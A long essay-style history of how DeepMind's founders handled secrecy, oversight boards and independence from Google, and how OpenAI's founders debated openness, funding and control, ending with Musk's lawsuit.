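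Fear of ridicule is the best-supported explanation for why the founders were discreet at all. Legg recalled that even Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had thought his forecast "pretty crazy". A company trying to recruit the students of researchers like them had good reason to talk about neuroscience and games first.

There is less evidence that the founders were hiding from competitors. Hodson reports that being in London helped DeepMind hire talented Europeans before Google and Facebook noticed them, but this does not prove that the founders sought obscurity for that reason.

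Safety might also have been a motive for secrecy. Legg warned in 2011 that greater awareness of AI risk could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. This is a real argument for keeping quiet, though he made it on a public website. Hodson found in 2019 that DeepMind was cautious about publishing because it did not want to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Google had owned the company for five years by then, so this is little evidence of its motives in its first three years.

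### One careful laboratory

Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by having only one group seriously try to build superintelligence. According to Mallaby, he imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on creating it safely. His models were the hidden town in New Mexico where American physicists built the atomic bomb and the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a boy genius whom the authorities train to save humanity. Hassabis read the novel during his doctorate and felt that it was about him.

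A laboratory with no close rival has time to stop for safety work, like the developer with a year's lead in Bostrom's later example. If all the best people work in the same laboratory, there is also nobody left to build advanced AI carelessly elsewhere.

Legg had argued for nearly the opposite in August 2009. In a blog post that *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces in part, he criticised the Singularity Institute for apparently believing that only a centrally coordinated project could produce a safe AGI. He compared relying on one project to "betting on one horse". He wanted a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while someone developed general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

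Both plans left most of the safety work until somebody was close to AGI, so they would work only if the people in charge recognised that moment and were free to slow down. Hassabis's plan also required everyone else to stay out or join him. But he could not fund such a laboratory without persuading very rich people that AGI was possible and enormously important, and anyone he persuaded could decide to build it without him, as Musk later did. His plan gave the public no part in the decision.

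Mallaby says the idea occasionally came up in conversation, so it may have been more of a hope than a plan. Hassabis has since told Mallaby that he is succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 Hassabis was negotiating to sell DeepMind. Hodson thought he didn't need to, because the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. But in Mallaby's account, as the Millicosm reviewer retells it, salaries in AI were rising fast, Thiel would not or could not supply the money DeepMind needed, and Hassabis was spending half his time raising funds in California, which he hated. Both accounts could be right if DeepMind had enough money to survive but not enough to keep its researchers once richer companies wanted to hire them.

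Google became interested after Musk boasted about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself and resented losing. Facebook offered more money than Google, and the two main books give different reasons why its bid failed. *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of Olson's history of the AI race, says the founders' concern for safety and ethics clashed with what Facebook wanted. Mallaby writes that Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and that he chose Google mainly for its computing power. If Mallaby is right, safety shaped the terms of the sale more than the choice of buyer.

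Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the price as $400 million, the newsletter AI Book Review gives $500 million in its *Book Review* of Mallaby, and Hodson gives $600 million. Under the deal, DeepMind would stay in London and keep some independence. The founders also obtained safety promises that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI, but neither promise lasted.

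The press learned about the board at once. An *Economist* article on the sale, *Machine learning*, mentioned both the board and Legg's view that AI running amok was the century's biggest existential risk. *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider* records that Business Insider found Legg's LessWrong answers and told its readers he thought his own team's advances might wipe out humanity. That overstated his view, because he had been discussing AI in general. On LessWrong, people discussing the sale in *Google may be trying to take over the world* already knew that Legg and Tallinn understood the danger, and one called the news of an ethics board a relief.

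Hodson revealed in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave a board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. The *Economist* described a much narrower role for the board, considering the appropriate use of machine learning in Google's products. A source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, which makes it hard to call independent. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

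The founders and Google did not tell the public who would control advanced AI if DeepMind succeeded in building it. This is the clearest case of concealment in DeepMind's early history. The founders had told their investors about the danger, and Legg had written about it publicly. But for five years outsiders did not know that a contract settled who would be in control, and in 2019 they still had no official list of those people.

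## What happened to the outside oversight that DeepMind was promised?

Within days of the sale to Google, outsiders were asking what DeepMind's ethics board was for. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether the founders wanted it as an ordinary precaution or as a last hope of saving humanity from extinction. They mentioned that Google had bought seven robotics companies in a single month, including one with military contracts. They also said that people gossip when they lack information. Google did not name the board's members.

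Over the next seven years DeepMind's founders tried to give people outside Google a say over their most powerful technology, first through this board and then by making DeepMind partly independent. Neither plan worked, and the public learned about both mainly from leaks and books.

### A single meeting

The board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, with Musk as host, according to Cade Metz and colleagues at *The New York Times*. DeepMind's founders attended, as did Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, the philosopher who later wrote about secrecy and the atomic bomb. The DeepMind founders said they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Mustafa Suleyman warned that AI would spread disinformation and take people's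 jobs, and that the public would blame Google. Schmidt and Page thought these worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

The secret agreement that Hodson revealed gave an ethics board control of AGI, but nobody had built AGI, so the board had little to do. Nobody outside the companies knew who would decide when a system counted as AGI.

Some of the guests also had a conflict of interest. Within four months Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a new competitor, so DeepMind could hardly keep telling them its plans. This was a good reason to replace them, but it does not explain why the board never met again.

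DeepMind kept talking as if the board existed. In a magazine profile published more than seven months after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis described an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and expected to disclose their names "shortly" (quoted in pbokelly, 2016, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial*). In January 2017 *The Guardian* asked who sat on the board and whether it had ever met, and DeepMind refused to answer either question, according to the copy of the article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

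Hassabis may have been describing a different body from the one that met at SpaceX, perhaps the one in the secret agreement. He may also have hoped to revive the board. But a wish to protect the members' privacy cannot explain why DeepMind would not say whether they had met. People who read that the board existed would naturally have assumed it was active.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told *The Guardian* that, as far as he knew, Google's offer had not been the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

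### Project Mario

The founders' next plan was more ambitious, because it would have changed who controlled the whole company. In March 2026, the magazine *Colossus* published an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis that describes the plan. The talks were confidential and code-named Project Mario.

Under the plan, DeepMind's board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independent members, who would decide if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. Alphabet would go from complete control of DeepMind to a third of the votes, though it would presumably still provide most of its funding.

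By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. But Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was central to Google. Alphabet's structure was meant to let speculative businesses, such as self-driving cars, run separately from the search engine that paid for them. DeepMind could be treated as one of these if AGI was far off, but if every Google product was going to depend on AI, letting DeepMind run separately would mean giving away part of the main business.

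DeepMind's leaders also made plans to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman offered $1 billion. This improved their bargaining position only slightly, because Alphabet owned DeepMind and could refuse to sell it. The money could have paid for a new laboratory if enough researchers had quit, but they would have had to leave their code and Google's computers behind.

In June 2017, DeepMind's founders told staff about the new arrangement at a gathering in Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands, before they had secured it. Metz and colleagues report that Google responded to the attempted breakaway by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and staff, who stayed.

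The deal still looked possible in 2018, when a new term sheet provided for $15 billion of funding over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss, which Hodson gives as £282 million. Google was probably taking the idea seriously at that stage, since it would have had little reason to discuss such a sum if it meant only to stall. But it did not sign a final agreement.

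Google called off the talks, and Hassabis told the staff on a video call in late April 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* made the news public the next month, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which also draws on the *Journal*, DeepMind's managers had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

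Instead, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, as The Verge reported in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google noted that Suleyman was one of the reviewers, but by then he worked for Google. DeepMind replied to the reports that it had explored various structures over the years and that the partnership had been very good for its research.

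### Why Google could refuse

Google owned DeepMind, paid for its research and supplied its computers, so it could end the talks at any time and keep everything it had. The only threat DeepMind's founders could make was to leave. Hodson thought this gave them some leverage, because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather keep them in London than lose them to Facebook. But leaving would have been expensive for the founders too. They had to stay for several years to collect all the money from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended this period by two years.

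The founders also lost a sympathetic boss in December 2019, when Page, who had long been interested in AGI, handed Alphabet over to Pichai. Pichai had objected to Project Mario at the start, and the talks ended less than a year and a half after he took over. The handover probably weakened DeepMind's position, but the timing doesn't prove that it decided the outcome.

Google had reasonable objections to the plan. It had bought DeepMind openly, funded it through years of losses and, as late as 2019, hardly interfered with its research. Under the proposed board, three people with no money at stake could have voted with DeepMind to withhold technology that Google's products depended on. It was also not obvious that nine people picked in private would protect the public better than the managers of a large company, who at least have to answer to shareholders, courts and regulators. DeepMind's founders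 wanted to stop one company from controlling AGI, but their plan would have given control to a small group the public had not chosen either.

It was also hard to find independent directors whom both sides could trust. The directors had to understand AI, but many of the rich and well-connected people who did, including Musk and Hoffman, were investing in it. Outsiders could bring political trouble too. In 2019 Google set up a council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was supposed to meet four times that year, but Google dissolved it after little more than a week because of a controversy over several of its members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). At the time, Google was still negotiating with DeepMind about independent directors, who would have had far more power than the council.

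Hassabis came to doubt that such directors would help. After failing to get a governance board for DeepMind, he raised serious objections to having any board. He told Mallaby that a board would probably make the wrong choice in a crisis. He also thought it unrealistic to write a safety charter years in advance, because the people writing it would probably set the wrong limits.

### What the public could see

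The founders wanted independence because they believed that AGI might be dangerous for everyone, but they told almost no one outside the two companies about the talks. The talks lasted for years, and the usual reason for negotiating in private, that a leak can unsettle staff and investors, justifies only a few months of secrecy. The secrecy also made it easier for Google to refuse. Google had promised independent directors only in private, so it could drop the idea with a call to the staff and did not have to explain publicly why it had changed its mind.

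Meanwhile, DeepMind publicly presented itself as a leader in AI ethics. In October 2017, four months after the announcement at Aviemore, it launched a unit that researched the effects of AI but had no say in who would control AGI. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that "technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work".

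DeepMind's health division did have outside reviewers whose names were public. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel in 2016 because the division handled hospital patients' records. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, he feared the panel was window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, thought it provided more radical oversight than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak freely in public.

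In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and critics thought the merger broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. The panel's members could criticise the merger but had no power to stop it.

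### Trust instead of a contract

After the talks failed, Hassabis tried to influence Google from within. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He said he then decided to put the same energy into earning Google's trust, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. Hassabis ran the combined group, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. This gave him more influence over Google's AI than he had had as the head of a separate laboratory, but also made him responsible for its main commercial products.

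The agreement about military work tested this approach. Hassabis has said that under the 2014 deal "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". This is broader than a ban on weapons, but outsiders can't check the wording because the contract is secret. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Shane Legg signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The same year, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

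Google removed both exclusions in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. When an interviewer later asked him whether he had compromised on the terms of the sale to build AGI, he said he didn't think so. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that AI companies therefore needed to work with governments. He also claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

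His argument about democracies is a legitimate reason to change a policy, but it does not show that the policy stayed the same. A promise to weigh benefits against harms allows any use the company decides is worthwhile, including uses that a rule against weapons would forbid.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to persuade his company to refuse as well. In July 2026 he published an account of what happened, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

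A longer version of Turner's account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says that about 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have banned the use of Google's AI in weapons without proper human control over each attack. A review body of seven senior employees would have advised on contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report to the AI staff would have disclosed any such decision. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy officials evaluate it. Their junior staff seemed enthusiastic about it, but the officials never gave him an answer.

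In late April the press reported that Google had signed. The agreement says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner, who left on 9 June, considers the restriction worthless because it isn't binding.

Google's managers told staff that the company was offering the government its commercial models on standard industry terms, and that this was a responsible way to support national security. Google could also point out that in February 2026 it had dropped out of a Pentagon contest to build software for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

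Turner argues that Google DeepMind broke its founding promise and, apparently, the 2018 pledge. He is right about the founding promise if Hassabis described the 2014 terms accurately, since Google DeepMind makes Gemini and the Pentagon is now a customer. The evidence on the 2018 pledge is weaker, because the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons and nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has used Gemini in one. But Google gave up the right to forbid that use, and since the work is classified, people who signed the pledge may never find out whether they are keeping it.

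Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign, but guesses that he did not. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

Turner gives only one employee's view of the negotiations, and he admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But any concessions Hassabis won do not appear in the reported terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says he would have accepted that Pichai had overruled Hassabis, and blames Hassabis mainly for insisting that DeepMind had kept to its principles.

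### An appeal to governments

Hassabis now wants governments to provide some of the oversight that Google would not accept from a private board. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed an American standards body for the most capable AI models. Industry would pay for most of it, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, an idea that Axios emphasised in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

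This is consistent with his remark that a governance board would fail in a crisis, because a board at DeepMind could have restrained only DeepMind, and its rivals would have carried on. A regulator can impose the same requirements on every company, so the careful ones do not fall behind. It can also enforce its decisions against an owner who disagrees, which DeepMind's founders could never do.

Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes doubt that this particular body would be strong enough. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests found a dangerous model. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape the tests by keeping a model private and using it to build more powerful ones. Peter Wildeford worried that the industry would come to control its own regulator. That danger would be familiar to Hassabis, since DeepMind's work had ended up under a council of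 Google executives.

Three weeks after publishing the proposal, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote to staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI approached. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers said DeepMind was losing some of its remaining independence, and one called the change a "small step" in a long trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), saying London was still central and DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

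## Why was OpenAI founded, and how open did its founders mean it to be?

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and he asked whether it should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December.

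Altman made about half of the race argument in his email. He assumed that somebody would build advanced AI and that it mattered who did. He promised to support regulation, but he did not explain why a YC lab would be more careful than Google, or ask whether another competitor would make everyone hurry.

Outsiders can read this exchange because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and both sides released old messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The collection has gaps, because both sides chose what to release while trying to win a lawsuit, and the founders discussed some matters only by phone or in person. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he would rather not put his thoughts about fundraising in an email. Still, most of the messages were written years before anyone had to defend them in court.

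### Public warnings and a private plan

Altman had already told the public how dangerous he thought AI was. In a blog post that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but unlikely to kill everybody. In a second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, he called on governments to regulate the technology. In early June he told a conference audience that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. Galef (2015) quotes this remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

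Altman was open about the danger, but the conference audience did not know that he had just proposed to Musk that they build such a machine themselves. Readers of Shane Legg's 2011 answers about AI risk, which did not mention DeepMind, had been in much the same position.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because it seemed safest to him for many people to hold the power. Seven to ten researchers would start in a spare YC building. They would get shares in YC's start-ups, which could make them rich but whose value would not depend on what they built. Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict between profit and safety. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates,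 the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

The first plan for spreading the power of AI widely would therefore have left the hardest decisions to a board of five men, four of them billionaires. They never formed the board, and OpenAI opened with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, but the public had no more say in the plan than in DeepMind's.

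In the same email, Altman mentioned a letter in favour of regulation. He wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was under way, then publish it with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking a lot about what constraints the world needed. He had been writing about such constraints on his blog since February, so the message would have given a slightly false impression of how he came to his views.

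Musk had a more personal quarrel with Google. According to Cade Metz and colleagues at *The New York Times*, he argued about AI with Larry Page at his own birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk later described the insult as the last straw. But if the party was in July, he had already accepted Altman's plan, so the argument may have strengthened his commitment but cannot have started the project.

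In August, about two months after agreeing to help found a competitor, Musk hosted the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. None of the released emails mentions him telling DeepMind's founders about this agreement. If he hadn't, they discussed the risks of their technology with him without knowing he was a rival.

### The announcement

Greg Brockman, previously the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who left Google to join, announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015) described a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole and did not need to make money. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI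 could damage society if built or used incorrectly.

That is much milder than what Altman had written ten months before. The founders' emails suggest that recruiting was the reason. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and Brockman thought it most important that the message appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Many researchers still found talk of AGI eccentric, as Legg had learned at DeepMind, and a warning about extinction might have put them off. But Brockman also said he didn't want "to pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. The announcement is only a weak case of understatement, because Altman's essay was online under his own name.

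Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk drafted a sentence about spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". In the copy of the announcement that the Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from a blogger's quotation of the sentence six days later and from OpenAI's own page now. Either OpenAI cut the word within a week or two versions were circulating from the start.

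The $1 billion in funding that OpenAI announced was less solid than it sounded. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In the announcement, OpenAI named nine donors, including Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, and said they had together committed $1 billion. It also said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

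According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly a seventh of the announced $1 billion. Musk chose the figure for how it would sound, although he was rich enough to keep his promise and the founders had written only that the money was "committed". A researcher who turned down Google because OpenAI had a billion dollars behind it was relying mainly on Musk's word. In 2017, according to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during an argument over control, and Reid Hoffman covered the salaries.

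### "Totally OK to not share the science"

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the idea that giving AI to everybody would make it safe in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined an atomic bomb that anyone could build at a workbench, but that would blow up half the world if the builder made a mistake. In his story, the elites were pleased that no country could monopolise the bomb and sent instructions to every household, and both hemispheres were destroyed within a week.

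On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the essay. The sender had seen Musk, Altman and their colleagues praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that their approach could increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied in less than an hour.

Sutskever wrote that the essay assumed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes quickly from modest to vastly superhuman abilities. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science".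 He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied five minutes later: "Yup".

OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, but it included the full email in a note.

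There is good evidence that the founders' safety reasoning was sincere, although some people take the email as proof that OpenAI's openness was a trick. In June 2015 Altman already expected an "ongoing conversation" about what the laboratory should and should not open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Both messages came before Alexander's essay, so the founders did not invent the exception to answer a critic. Their view was also a respectable one. Bostrom reached much the same view, and added that the long-run answer may depend on whether one gives priority to people alive today or counts future generations equally.

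The founders were also willing to tell a journalist about this policy. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He promised to give away the benefits either way. Musk approved the draft. Whether or not the magazine used the reply, the founders were probably not trying to keep the policy secret.

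Brockman left recruitment out of that reply, though, and it is the hardest part to defend. Researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations and let them talk to colleagues elsewhere. Those who wanted a few good years of publishing would get them. But some may have joined because they believed open science was the way to keep AI safe, and Sutskever expected to abandon it. They were entitled to know that before they turned down other offers.

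In November, Altman planned to refer to the rule about dangerous technology in the researchers' employment contracts. If he did, every recruit had at least a written hint that openness had limits. It is unclear from the released emails whether the final contracts included the clause.

On this evidence, the founders had a real safety policy, but they misled people by letting them believe OpenAI would stay open for longer than the policy implied, because this helped with hiring. They did little to mislead people about whether AI was dangerous. In April 2018, OpenAI stated clearly in its public charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Those concerns later did so, along with competition.

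By then they were already thinking about competition. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, warned Musk that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it on far more computers, so a laboratory that kept publishing but could not keep up might be helping Google "for free". Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that Karpathy was exactly right. That day Brockman had written to Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", although the announcement had promised to strongly encourage publishing. He was explaining why OpenAI had few papers at a conference, and the announcement had also counted blog posts and code as publishing, so he was not necessarily admitting to a broken promise, though his remark would have surprised a researcher who had joined to write papers.

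*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objects to the whole project because a close competitor gives DeepMind less time to be careful, which makes DeepMind more dangerous, whatever one thinks of it. It also objects that OpenAI's publishing made it easier for others to catch up, including people who might not care about safety. Sutskever's plan to become less open later answers part of the second objection but not the first, since a secretive rival can frighten a competitor as much as an open one, and perhaps more.

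### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money. Sutskever told Musk in July that AI progress depended on running very large experiments quickly. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was a real chance of "waking up to AGI". He expected the hardware to cost less than $10 billion, which was still many times what donors had given. The founders began to plan a for-profit company, which meant deciding who would control it.

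According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He told Sutskever that his control would "change quickly". He said the board would grow to about twelve members, or sixteen if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world, and his influence would fall to 25%. If everyone else they had asked to join was against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". On 15 September he created a company for this purpose, and OpenAI has since published its registration.

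Brockman and Sutskever had been ready to accept, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", they wrote, and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had shown them that absolute control was very important to him. He had also told them that they could always leave. They answered that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it.

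The letter was nearly as critical of Altman. They could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, because his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also criticised themselves. The prospect of becoming rich in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and they had not seriously considered what success would mean for the world because it had seemed too grand to imagine.

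Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

A few days later Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, reported that Altman had been bothered by how much Brockman and Sutskever told the staff about the talks, and felt it had distracted the staff. In January 2018, however, he consulted the safety team about another way to raise money, the sale of a new cryptocurrency, and found that they had many concerns. He planned to ask the whole staff for their opinions, while stressing that they must keep the idea confidential. The founders dropped the idea.

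At the end of that month Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI's best tool was the moral high ground. To keep it, he thought, they should try their best to remain a nonprofit and work harder on safety than the other institutions where Musk had noticed only a "fig leaf". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

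This is one of the plainest private statements of the danger in the emails, and it agrees with what Altman had published in 2015. The same message is also very optimistic, because Brockman believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Racing ahead looked much less reckless if he was right, but nobody had solved safety by 2021.

Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he called the only path that could even hope to compete with Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI announced that his departure would prevent a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI. This was true, since he was planning to build AGI at Tesla, but the announcement left out the months of argument over who should control the technology.

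Musk still saw drafts of OpenAI's important documents. In April he read the charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. He answered, "Sounds fine". In March 2019 Altman sent him the announcement of a new company that could take investors' money. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit's board remained in control. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

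### Musk's lawsuit

In October 2022 Musk learned that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, and texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, but said they had seen no other way to raise enough capital. Musk founded a competing company, xAI, the next year, and sued OpenAI in 2024.

Musk's lawyers told the court that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI had given up its commitments to open source and safety and enriched insiders. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's $38 million in donations had been unconditional, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They also said that he had supported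 a for-profit company himself and was trying to hurt a competitor. His complaint about open source was hard to reconcile with his "Yup" of 2016, when he agreed in writing that OpenAI need not share its science.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The three-week trial began in Oakland in late April. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all testified, and Altman's honesty came under attack. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported that the exhibits confirmed Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission.

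The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described a November 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal as the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He wrote that they could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they were going to become a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) a few months later. Two months earlier, he and Sutskever had told Musk, through Zilis, that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it. The entry shows that Brockman doubted the guarantee soon after offering it, and may also show that he was reluctant to say something false. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had picked misleading snippets from the journal and had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next.

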